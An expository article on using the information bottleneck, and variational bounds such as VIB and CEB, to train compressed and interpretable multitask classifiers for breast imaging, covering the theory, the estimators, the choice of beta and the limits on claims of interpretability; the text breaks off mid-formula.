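# The information bottleneck as a training objective for interpretable multitask networks in medical classification

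## What the information bottleneck asks of a network

Radiologists look for breast cancer on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and on ultrasound scans. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to read the same images. Such a network takes in the pixels of a scan and returns a label, benign or malignant, usually with a probability. It gives no reason for the label, so a physician who disagrees has no reasoning to examine. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* cites several studies whose networks reached at least 97% accuracy on their own test images, but describes all of these networks' predictions as inscrutable.

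A network can reach high accuracy by relying on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Medical images contain many. Physicians treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, for instance, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network that detects collapsed lungs and, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), found an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Part of the network's accuracy seems to have come from detecting the drain rather than the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also lists mammography among the fields where attributes such as a patient's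 age or race can act as unintended predictors.

One proposed remedy is the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory in which a network keeps the part of the input that predicts the label and discards the rest. As a training objective, it penalises the network for every bit of information about the input that it carries forward. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built a breast-imaging system, MIB-Net, around this principle and described it in *Information bottleneck-based interpretable multitask network for breast cancer classification and segmentation*. MIB-Net is a multitask network, meaning one network that gives several outputs. It classifies a tumour, segments it by marking which pixels of the image belong to it, and maps how much each region contributed to the diagnosis. Researchers usually grade a segmentation by its Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the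 predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their two areas. If the network marks 100 pixels, the radiologist marks 100, and 80 of them coincide, the Dice score is 0.8.

### Measuring information

The entropy of a label Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. If tumour and no tumour are equally likely, H(Y) is 1 bit. If only one scan in ten shows a tumour, H(Y) falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess of "no tumour" is right 90% of the time. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

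Mutual information, I(A;B), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B) is the uncertainty about B and H(B|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once A is known. It is symmetric in A and B, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a probability distribution p is from another distribution q. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The mutual information between A and B is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

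In a classifier, X is the input image and Y the label. The encoder is the part of the network that turns X into the latent representation Z, an internal code that is usually a list of numbers. The decoder predicts Y from Z alone. The encoder may add random noise, in which case a single image yields a distribution of codes, p(z|x). Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use the identity that I(X;Z) equals the average of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over images. This average measures how far the distribution of codes for one image typically is from the distribution for all images pooled together. If every image produces the same distribution of codes, Z carries no information about X.

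### The 1999 objective

The theory of lossy compression gives the fewest bits needed to describe a signal at a given level of distortion, but someone must first define distortion, and so decide which errors matter. This is hard for speech, because nobody knows exactly which features of the sound wave matter to a listener. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) addressed this gap by letting a second variable define relevance. For speech, that variable is the transcript if the goal is to recognise words, or the speaker's identity if the goal is to recognise the speaker. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the sound wave, so a code can be far shorter than the original signal and still preserve every word. In medical classification, the second variable is the diagnosis.

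The objective is then to choose the encoder that minimises

−I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z).

The first term improves as Z predicts the label better. The second penalizes all the information Z carries about the image, whether or not it is relevant to the label. The compression weight β sets the penalty per bit, so a larger β means stronger compression. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) places β this way, as does every formula from here on. The 1999 paper puts β on the other term, as I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), so a larger β there means *less* compression. The two values are reciprocals, so a β of 5 in the 1999 form is 0.2 here. This difference makes papers harder to compare. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses one convention in its first equation and the other in its second.

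Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. In the present convention,

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) / β).

An image tends to receive a code whose label probabilities resemble its own. Two images that imply the same probability of cancer receive the same codes, however different they look. As β grows, mismatches between the label probabilities of an image and its code matter less, and codes merge. Tishby and colleagues' algorithm finds such encoders by alternating between the equations, but it requires the full joint distribution of images and labels, which nobody has for mammograms. Deep networks therefore train on a variational loss, a computable substitute for the two mutual informations.

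For any encoder, Z is computed from X alone, so it cannot contain more information about the label Y than X does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Z is *sufficient* if the two sides are equal, meaning that it keeps all the information X contains about Y. The whole image is trivially sufficient, so a second condition is needed. Z is *minimal* if it has the smallest I(X;Z) among sufficient codes.

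### Four kinds of image

Suppose a hospital's images vary only in whether they show a tumour and whether they come from scanner A or scanner B, with all four combinations equally likely. The label Y indicates whether there is a tumour. An image then holds 2 bits, one for the tumour and one for the scanner, and the label holds 1. Lower values of the objective are better, and at β = 0.2 some possible codes compare as follows.

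| What Z records | Bits kept, I(X;Z) | Useful bits, I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 1 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
| Tumour or not | 1 | 1 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
| Scanner only | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tumour code scores best, because the code that records everything predicts the label equally well but incurs an extra penalty of 0.2 for including the scanner. When β is zero, these two codes tie at −1, so an objective based on prediction alone gives no reason to drop the scanner. When β is above 1, the penalty for each bit exceeds its predictive benefit, and the network does best with a constant code that ignores the image. Any β between 0 and 1 selects the right code in this toy case. Real images don't allow such a wide margin, because their evidence for a diagnosis comes in many pieces of unequal value.

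Much of the case for robustness is already visible here. Scanner differences are a realistic worry, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names scanner-specific artefacts and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts. Achille and Soatto call a variable a nuisance if it affects the image but is independent of the label. For any sufficient Z they prove that

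I(Z;nuisance) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, the number of bits Z keeps beyond those needed for the label. For the code that records everything, the surplus is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, all of it information about the scanner. For the tumour code, the surplus is zero, so no information about the scanner can remain. Removing the surplus therefore removes information about every nuisance, without anyone having to list them.

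That result depends on the scanner being *independent* of the label, but a shortcut by definition predicts the label in the training data. If 90% of the tumour images instead come from scanner A and 90% of the others from scanner B, the scanner carries 0.53 bits about the label. A code that records only the scanner then scores −0.53 + 0.2 = −0.33, which is better than the constant code. The tumour code is still better at −0.8, so minimising the objective favours it as long as the tumour is plain in the image. If tumours are faint and the network can read them only some of the time, the scanner adds predictive information on the training set, and a bottleneck with a modest β won't remove it. The objective removes only what is irrelevant to the training labels, so it can keep medically irrelevant information that helps predict them.

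### From compression to deep networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks. Each layer of a simple feedforward network receives only the output of the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality, no later layer can recover information about the label Y that an earlier layer loses. They proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer below, so that successive layers summarize the image more and more tightly.

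Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression should help on new data. They used an earlier bound on how much an estimate from n training examples can overstate the information Z carries about the label. The excess is at most of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes and K is the effective number of distinct codes, roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z). Removing one bit from Z halves K and therefore the bound, which would otherwise require four times as many images. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on data outside the training set.

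That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. A code of 10 bits has K of about 1,000, and with 1,000 training images and two classes the expression comes to about 65, whereas a yes-or-no label holds at most 1 bit. Unless the constant hidden in "of order" is tiny, the bound permits almost anything at that size. It shows that a very small code limits overfitting. It does not show that a network with a larger code must generalise badly, and the 2015 paper has no experiments to fill the gap. (Whether ordinary training compresses without being asked to is a separate dispute, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, survey.)

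The following year, Alemi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that the bottleneck reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. They noted that they were not presenting it as the best regulariser, which is a training technique that discourages overfitting. They also claimed robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model err. Their intuition was that a noisy encoder spreads each image over a region of codes, so a tiny change in the pixels is unlikely to affect the prediction. Papers often also use "robustness" to mean that a model copes with a new hospital's scanner, which is a different property.

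The claim about interpretability has other origins. Tishby and colleagues wrote in 1999 that understanding a signal also requires "specifying which features of X play a role in the prediction", which a bottleneck seems to do. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) separates work that uses bottlenecks for regularisation or robustness from work that uses them to reveal which information matters most to a model's computation. MIB-Net belongs to both groups. Wang and colleagues report better classification and segmentation than representative competing models on three breast-image datasets. They also say that the contribution map helps physicians understand the model's decisions, but the accuracy results are not evidence for this.

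### Compressed and understandable are different properties

A network that carries less information is not necessarily easier to interpret. Applying a one-to-one function to the code leaves mutual information unchanged, and Achille and Soatto point out that it also preserves sufficiency and minimality. For example, a code might use one number for the irregularity of a tumour's edge and another for its size. A second code could mix the two so that neither number means anything alone, but a decoder can still undo the mixing. Both codes have the same I(X;Z) and the same I(Z;Y), so the objective scores them equally, although a radiologist would prefer the first.

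A second difficulty is that a minimal sufficient code may not explain the diagnosis. When the image fully determines the label, such a code carries the same information as the label. In the four-image example, the best code was "tumour or not", which is the diagnosis itself. Someone who inspected that network to find out why it predicted "tumour" would find a single bit meaning "tumour". A physician would want to know about the edge, shape and position of the mass, but a strict bottleneck discards those details once the diagnosis is settled.

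Researchers who want a readable bottleneck therefore also restrict the form it takes. Paranjape and colleagues write that the ordinary learned code "is not human-interpretable", so their model instead picks a few sentences from the input text and predicts from those alone. The bottleneck controls how much text gets through, and a person can read the selected sentences. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compress a layer of concepts, which are attributes that people have named and labelled in advance. On a standard dataset of bird photographs, one such model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% with the added compression, though several variants lost a little accuracy on a second dataset. In both designs, Z is readable because it is made of sentences or named concepts, while the compression limits how much information it carries.

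A code can be readable without being compressed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models, when trained without an explicit information penalty, let extra information about the input leak into the concept values. For example, the value of a unit labelled "wing colour" may also encode the background.

In practice, the shortest description of what a network does may still tend to be one that people can grasp. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a version of this idea as a conjecture, and none of its formal results depend on it. A low I(X;Z) in a breast classifier is therefore evidence only of compression. Finding out whether anyone can understand the model better requires checking its explanations against what the network used and testing them with the physicians who would read them.

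## Turning the principle into a loss that can be trained

Training a network on the information bottleneck objective requires values for I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), but nobody can compute either for real scans. I(X;Z) is the average of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over images. The encoder supplies p(z|x), but p(z) pools the codes of every image a scanner could produce, weighted by each image's probability:

p(z) = ∫ p(z|x) p(x) dx.

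As with the 1999 algorithm, the distribution of images, p(x), is unknown, because a hospital's archive is only a sample from it. The same problem affects I(Z;Y), which depends on p(y|z), the true probability of each diagnosis given a code. Calculating that probability requires averaging over all the images that could have produced the code.

According to Alemi and colleagues, the calculation is feasible only if image, label and code are all discrete or jointly Gaussian. The discrete case is practical only when there are few possible values, and scans fit neither case. General-purpose estimators of mutual information don't solve the problem either, according to Dong's *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* (2026). Estimators based on distances between neighbouring data points scale poorly to the number of dimensions in medical images. Neural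 estimators, which train a second network to approximate the mutual information, handle more dimensions but give more variable estimates.

Training does not require the exact values if there are bounds to use instead, which are quantities that can be computed from a small batch of images and always lie on the same side of the true value. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues provides one bound for each mutual information term.

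### From mutual information to two computable terms

Both bounds follow from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

The prediction term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y|Z) is the average of −log p(y|z). VIB replaces the unknown p(y|z) with q(y|z), the probability that the decoder assigns to the label. This raises the average by exactly the mean of KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)), which is zero or more. So

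I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−log q(y|z)].

H(Y) depends only on the data, so the network can raise this bound only by lowering the average of −log q(y|z), which is the cross-entropy loss normally used to train classifiers. A decoder that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training an ordinary classifier therefore already maximises a lower bound on I(Z;Y), and the new part of VIB is the other term.

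For compression, the unknown distribution is p(z). VIB replaces it with r(z), known as the prior, which the designer chooses. The substitution again adds a KL divergence:

average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z).

The left-hand side involves only the encoder's output and the chosen prior, so a computer can evaluate it one image at a time. Adding the two terms gives the VIB loss for an image x with label y:

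−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

Apart from the constant H(Y), the average of this loss is an upper bound on the information bottleneck objective. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the bound is exact when the decoder and the prior are optimal, that is, when q(y|z) equals p(y|z) and r(z) equals p(z). A trained network generally achieves neither, so some gap remains in both terms.

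### The Gaussian encoder

Alemi and colleagues use an encoder that outputs two numbers for each unit of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The unit's value is then a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. For r(z) they use a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every unit. If the units' noise is independent, the KL term is a sum over units of

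½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for some scan has a KL of ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The shifted mean accounts for 0.50 nats and the narrow spread for the other 0.32. A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every scan has a KL of zero, and its value is just noise. To transmit something about the scan, such as how irregular a tumour's edge is, the encoder must vary the mean or the spread from scan to scan, and each departure from the prior increases the KL. At β = 0.001, 256 units at 0.82 nats each would add 0.21 to the loss, the same increase as lowering the predicted probability of the correct diagnosis from 1 to 0.81.

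Random draws complicate training. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in each weight alters the loss, and a draw from a distribution has no obvious derivative with respect to that distribution's mean. Alemi and colleagues use the reparameterisation trick, which comes from earlier work on variational autoencoders. The computer draws ε from a standard normal distribution, which doesn't depend on the network, and sets

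z = μ + σε.

If the draw of ε is 0.6, the unit above has the value z = 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. With ε fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises z by 0.006. The gradient can therefore pass through z to the encoder's weights, and a single draw of ε per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

### The training loop

1. Choose a compression weight β and a prior r(z), usually a standard normal.
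2. Take a batch of labelled images from the training set.
3. Run each image through the encoder to get a mean and a standard deviation for every unit.
4. Draw a fresh ε for every unit and compute z = μ + σε.
5. Run z through the decoder to get class probabilities, and take −log of the probability of the correct label.
6. Compute the KL term from the means and standard deviations, and sum it over units.
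7. Multiply the KL term by β, add it to the result of step 5, and average over the batch.
8. Adjust the weights of encoder and decoder together by gradient descent.
9. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

For a new image, the finished network can predict from one draw of z or average its predictions over several. Alemi and colleagues found that a dozen draws were enough to get any benefit from averaging. Converting an ordinary classifier requires doubling the outputs of one layer and adding a random number generator and the KL formula, so adding the method to an existing medical network takes little work.

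### The 2016 accuracy results

Alemi and colleagues ran their first test on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The encoder passed each image's 784 pixels through two layers of 1,024 units and produced 256 means and 256 standard deviations. The decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The team trained for 200 passes through the data, in batches of 100, with no other regulariser.

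"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" compares VIB with three other regularisers. Dropout switches off random units during training, label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, and a confidence penalty discourages overconfident predictions.

| Method | Test error in Alemi and colleagues' runs | Test error in other teams' runs |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.38% | |
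| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | 1.17% |

On 10,000 test images, VIB made only four fewer errors than the best confidence-penalty run, which an earlier team had published. In *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, Yu, Yu and Príncipe (2021) reran the original VIB code and got the second VIB figure, 1.17%, which removes that lead. The MNIST results suggest that VIB regularises about as well as the better alternatives of its time.

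A second test used ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The team trained a small VIB network on the 1,536 numbers that an existing network computed for each photograph. With β = 0.01 it reached 80.12% accuracy, against 78.75% for the same design without the noise and penalty. The bottleneck therefore improved the small network, but not beyond the 80.4% that the existing network already scored. Digits and everyday photographs also differ greatly from images of tumours, where the deciding detail may occupy a few pixels.

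### Why the code has to be noisy

Ordinary networks are deterministic, meaning they give each image one exact code. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) showed that the original objective cannot train such a network.

They proved that if pixel values vary continuously, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights in networks with several common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Intuitively, an exact real number has unlimited decimal places, so a code can preserve the finest differences between images. A penalty that is infinite for nearly every network can't be used to choose between them.

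On a real training set, which is finite, the penalty is also finite, but it changes in steps. If 1,000 training images all have different codes, I(X;Z) on that set is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however close together the codes are. It falls only when two images receive exactly the same code. A small change to the weights almost never causes this, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and cannot guide training.

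Noise solves both problems. Once two codes lie closer together than the spread of the noise, a single draw no longer identifies the image that produced it, and I(X;Z) falls smoothly as the codes move closer. Noise also affects which codes score best. In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples, the inputs lie in four intervals that alternate between two classes. One network moves each class to its own side of a threshold, and a second leaves the classes alternating, so it needs a more complicated rule to read off the class. The two networks score the same without noise, but the first scores better once a little noise is added.

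VIB's bound also makes it differ from the original objective. Doubling every code, including its noise, leaves mutual information unchanged because the mapping is one-to-one, but it changes the KL term. The unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 becomes one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and its KL term rises from 0.82 to 2.00 nats. VIB therefore penalises the position and spread of the codes as well as their information content, and pulls them into a compact region around zero.

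Amjad and Geiger argue that VIB's reported successes must be at least partly due to these changes rather than to the information bottleneck principle. They also point to invertible networks, which keep all the information in the input through every layer and still matched the best classifiers of the time. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, likewise consider it unclear whether the benefits come from the principle or from some unrelated mechanism. If a medical network becomes more accurate after a VIB layer is added, that is evidence that the layer helps. Attributing the gain to discarded information would require a comparison with a network that has the same noise and a penalty unrelated to information.

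### A separate prior for each class

A single standard normal prior suits classification poorly. Suppose that half of a dataset's images show tumours, that every tumour image has a code with mean 1, and that every other image has a code with mean −1, all with standard deviation 0.5. The code carries information only about an image's class, and that information is imperfect because the two bell curves overlap slightly. The KL term is still 0.82 nats per image, more than the 0.69 nats (1 bit) in the label. The true I(X;Z) is about 0.63 nats. The remaining 0.19 nats are the gap KL(p(z)‖r(z)), which arises because one bell curve centred on zero fits two clusters badly.

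Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives each class its own prior. His method, CEB, penalises I(X;Z|Y), the information that the code holds about the image once the class is known. This equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), which for a sufficient code is the surplus in Achille and Soatto's bound. Fischer minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y),

which has the same solutions as the original objective with β = 1/(1 + γ). The two methods differ in their bounds. CEB replaces r(z) with a learned distribution b(z|y), and its loss for one image is

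log p(z|x) − log b(z|y) − γ log q(y|z).

In the tumour example, b(z|y) can match each cluster exactly, which makes the penalty zero. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) states more generally that a prior ignoring the class gives a looser bound on I(X;Z|Y).

The tighter bound is useful in practice because CEB's penalty can reach zero while the code still identifies the class. A VIB penalty of zero means that the code is useless, so the right target is an unknown positive number. Fischer also warns that VIB's KL term can settle at the amount of information the label requires while the code holds less than that. The tumour example has the same problem, since the KL term is above 0.69 nats although the code has lost some of the information about the diagnosis.

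### Estimating compression from the codes themselves

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, keep the cross-entropy and the Gaussian noise but do without a chosen prior. They approximate p(z) from the training images' own codes by centring a Gaussian on each one. If f(x) is an image's code before noise, the estimate is

Î = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / 2(η² + σ²))] − (d/2) log[σ²/(η² + σ²)].

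Here N is the number of images, d is the number of units and σ is the standard deviation of the encoder's noise. The width η spreads each training code slightly to allow for images outside the training set. When η is negligible, the second term vanishes and the first acts as a soft count of distinguishable codes, equal to log N if all the codes are far apart and zero if they coincide.

The estimate should be closer to I(X;Z) than VIB's bound is, and it is exact for the training images when their codes form well-separated clusters. It requires comparing every pair of images in a batch, so doubling the batch size quadruples the computation. Kolchinsky and colleagues use larger batches for this term than for the cross-entropy, because small batches give poor estimates when the code has many units. They left a thorough comparison with VIB for later work.

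Yu and colleagues also compare codes pairwise, but their method works in a deterministic network. For a batch of n images, they build a matrix K with entries

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2w²),

where w is a width that they set from the typical distance between neighbours. Entries are near 1 for similar codes and near 0 for distant ones. Dividing K by its trace, the sum of its diagonal, gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1, as probabilities do. The matrix-based Rényi entropy of order α is

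H_α(A) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σᵢ λᵢ(A)^α.

In a batch of four scans, for example, if all four codes are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If the codes are far apart, all four eigenvalues are ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. If the codes form two tight pairs far from each other, the entropy is 1 bit. Intermediate distances give intermediate values, so the gradient is useful even without noise.

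To get a mutual information, Yu and colleagues build a second matrix B from the images. They multiply A and B entry by entry and rescale the product to trace 1, which gives the joint entropy H_α(A,B). Then

I_α(A;B) = H_α(A) + H_α(B) − H_α(A,B).

*Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) notes that as α approaches 1, the matrix-based entropy resembles Shannon entropy, which is used to define ordinary mutual information. The two remain different quantities. By Amjad and Geiger's argument, the true I(X;Z) of a deterministic network is still infinite or piecewise constant, and training instead lowers a substitute whose value depends on w. Finding the eigenvalues also takes a lot of computation for large batches, and *Optimal Randomized Approximations for Matrix based Renyi's Entropy* (2022) offers an approximation that takes less.

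On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Yu and colleagues' method cut the error of a standard network from 7.36% to 5.66%. Adding VIB instead raised it to 9.31%. The comparison is uneven because they tried a range of β for their own method but tested VIB only at the value that Alemi and colleagues had recommended. Label smoothing reduced the error to 5.78% without estimating information.

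*Oil-Painting Style Classification Using ResNet with Conditional Information Bottleneck Regularization* (Dang, Duan and Chen, 2025) combines the Rényi estimate with Fischer's conditional penalty. On 7,740 paintings from 12 artistic movements, the resulting network reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for the plain network, 61.2% with VIB and 61.6% with Yu and colleagues' method. This suggests that conditioning on the class helps when classes overlap, but the evidence comes only from paintings. The diagnostic model SMILE also uses the Rényi estimate.

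### Simpler penalties and newer proposals

Kirsch and colleagues look for the simplest penalty that still bounds the objective. Because I(X;Z|Y) ≤ H(Z|Y) ≤ H(Z), they penalise an entropy instead of a mutual information. Without noise this fails, because the entropy of a continuous code has no lower limit. A network can keep reducing it by shrinking all its codes towards zero, and the decoder can scale them back up until rounding errors interfere. Adding Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.24 keeps the entropy from falling below zero.

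For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest possible entropy, so limiting the variance of the codes also limits their entropy. Kirsch and colleagues offer one penalty on the variance within each class, another on the overall variance, and a third on the squared length of the code. The last gives the loss

−log q(y|z) + γ‖z‖².

If the standard deviations σ in VIB are fixed, the KL formula reduces to ½μ² plus a constant, so the squared-length penalty amounts to VIB with fixed σ. Kirsch and colleagues caution that γ in this version doesn't correspond to any fixed β in the original objective. They used this penalty to train an 18-layer network on full-sized photographs from ten ImageNet classes and reached 90% test accuracy. Separate estimates of the mutual informations showed the expected trade-off between compression and prediction.

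The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What stands in for I(X;Z) | Main assumption | Extra work for a batch of n images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | An upper bound, from one prior | All codes together resemble the prior | Proportional to n |
| CEB | An upper bound on I(X;Z\|Y), from one prior per class | Each class's codes resemble its prior | Proportional to n, plus learning the priors |
| Nonlinear IB | A kernel estimate | Gaussians around the training codes describe p(z) | Proportional to n² |
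| Matrix-based Rényi | A kernel-based substitute | The kernel width suits the codes | About n³ for exact eigenvalues |
| Squared length | A loose bound on the code's entropy | Fixed Gaussian noise | Almost none |

Research on the estimation problem continues. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach*, rewrote the problem so that only one variable needs optimising. They proved that their neural estimator approaches the true solution asymptotically and tested it on synthetic data and MNIST. *IBNorm* (2025) avoids estimation by building a compression-inspired step into the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside a network. It argues that explicit estimators add computation and extra settings, and sometimes make training unstable. In biomedicine, Dong's 2026 framework still uses the two variational bounds from 2016,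 extended to several sources of data.

### What a loose bound means for compression

VIB's KL term is an upper bound on how much information a code carries. If the KL averages 20 bits over a large set of held-out scans, the encoder passes on at most about 20 bits per scan. The ImageNet network's figure of roughly 45 bits is also an upper bound.

A high KL doesn't show that a code carries much information. If an encoder gives every scan a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL is 4.5 nats per unit, but the code reveals nothing about the scan because its distribution is always the same. If training then moved the mean to zero, the KL would fall to 0, which would look like strong compression on a graph even though I(X;Z) was zero throughout. Likewise, a network with a KL of 20 bits may retain more information than one with a KL of 30 bits, if the second network's codes fit the prior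 worse.

Subtracting the cross-entropy from the label entropy H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information the code holds about the label. With two equally common diagnoses, H(Y) is 0.69 nats, so a cross-entropy of 0.20 nats on held-out scans implies that the code holds at least 0.49 nats of information about the diagnosis. A higher cross-entropy might mean that the code lost the information, or only that the decoder failed to use it.

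Kernel methods give weaker guarantees. Kolchinsky and colleagues' estimate is an upper bound only if their mixture of Gaussians describes p(z) well, and the Rényi quantity is not a bound on Shannon's mutual information. The choice of estimator can also determine whether compression appears. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Saxe and colleagues estimated information by sorting activations into bins and found no compression phase in networks with the common ReLU activation. Yu and colleagues used the Rényi estimate with a very small β and plotted a clear compression phase. Amjad and Geiger conclude that when the true value is infinite, such an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

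Researchers can tighten the bound for a trained VIB network by freezing the encoder, fitting a more flexible prior to its codes, and recomputing the KL on held-out scans. Dong lists mixture models and learned priors as alternatives to the standard normal. In the tumour example, a mixture of two bell curves centred at 1 and −1 would lower the reported figure from 0.82 nats to the true value of 0.63.

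## Choosing how strongly to compress and measuring the result

Researchers have to choose the compression weight β themselves, because the VIB loss does not determine it. Alemi and colleagues used 0.001 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for photographs. A good value for mammograms could be quite different, because it depends on the number of training images, the reliability of the labels, the size of the network and how well the prior fits the codes. Researchers therefore usually run a sweep, training the same network at many values of β and comparing the results.

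### Running a sweep

On medical images, a sweep could go as follows.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by patient, so that two images of one person never end up in different sets.
2. Choose values of β separated by a constant factor, such as 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and add β = 0 as a baseline.
3. Train the network several times at each value, from different random starting weights.
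4. On the validation set, record the average KL term, the cross-entropy and the AUC, both overall and for each class.
5. Plot all three against β. Then plot H(Y) minus the cross-entropy against the KL term, with one point for each β.
6. Choose β from the validation results, and only then run the chosen network on the test set.

The final plot in step 5 is an *information plane*, with information about the scan on the horizontal axis and information about the diagnosis on the vertical axis. VIB gives an upper bound on the first and a lower bound on the second, so a code's true position is above and to the left of its plotted point, apart from sampling error.

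The β with the lowest validation cross-entropy is the natural choice for accuracy, but if the code should carry little information about the scan beyond what the tasks require, it makes more sense to use the largest β whose validation cross-entropy is still within run-to-run variation of the lowest value.

When β is too large, the network collapses. The encoder gives every scan the same distribution of codes, the KL term falls to zero, and the decoder receives only noise, so it can do no better than predict the class frequencies. If 10% of the scans show cancer, every scan gets a probability of 0.10, the cross-entropy equals H(Y) at 0.33 nats, and the AUC is 0.5. Accuracy is still 90%, so anyone who tracks only accuracy during a sweep can miss the collapse.

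### The learnability threshold

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, worked out where collapse begins. They call a dataset learnable at a given β if some code scores better than a constant one. A constant code scores zero, so a better code needs I(Z;Y) to exceed β I(X;Z). The threshold is therefore the highest ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z) that any code can approach. By the data processing inequality this ratio is never above 1, so no dataset is learnable at β = 1 or more. (Wu and colleagues put β on the other term, so the values here are the reciprocals of theirs.)

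Noisy labels lower the threshold that β must stay below for a network to learn. Wu and colleagues trained VIB networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels at random. The networks did no better than chance until β fell below about 0.31. For two equally common classes whose labels flip with probability ρ, their formula gives a threshold of (1 − 2ρ)², which is 0.36 at 20% noise and only 0.04 at 40%. The network itself may account for part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.31. Networks with 128 units per hidden layer needed a lower β to learn than networks with 512, because separating the classes poorly has the same effect as having noisier labels.

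Hospitals rarely know their label noise, so Wu and colleagues also give a more general condition. For any subset Ω of the images, a network can learn something if

β < [Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1] / [1/p(Ω) − 1],

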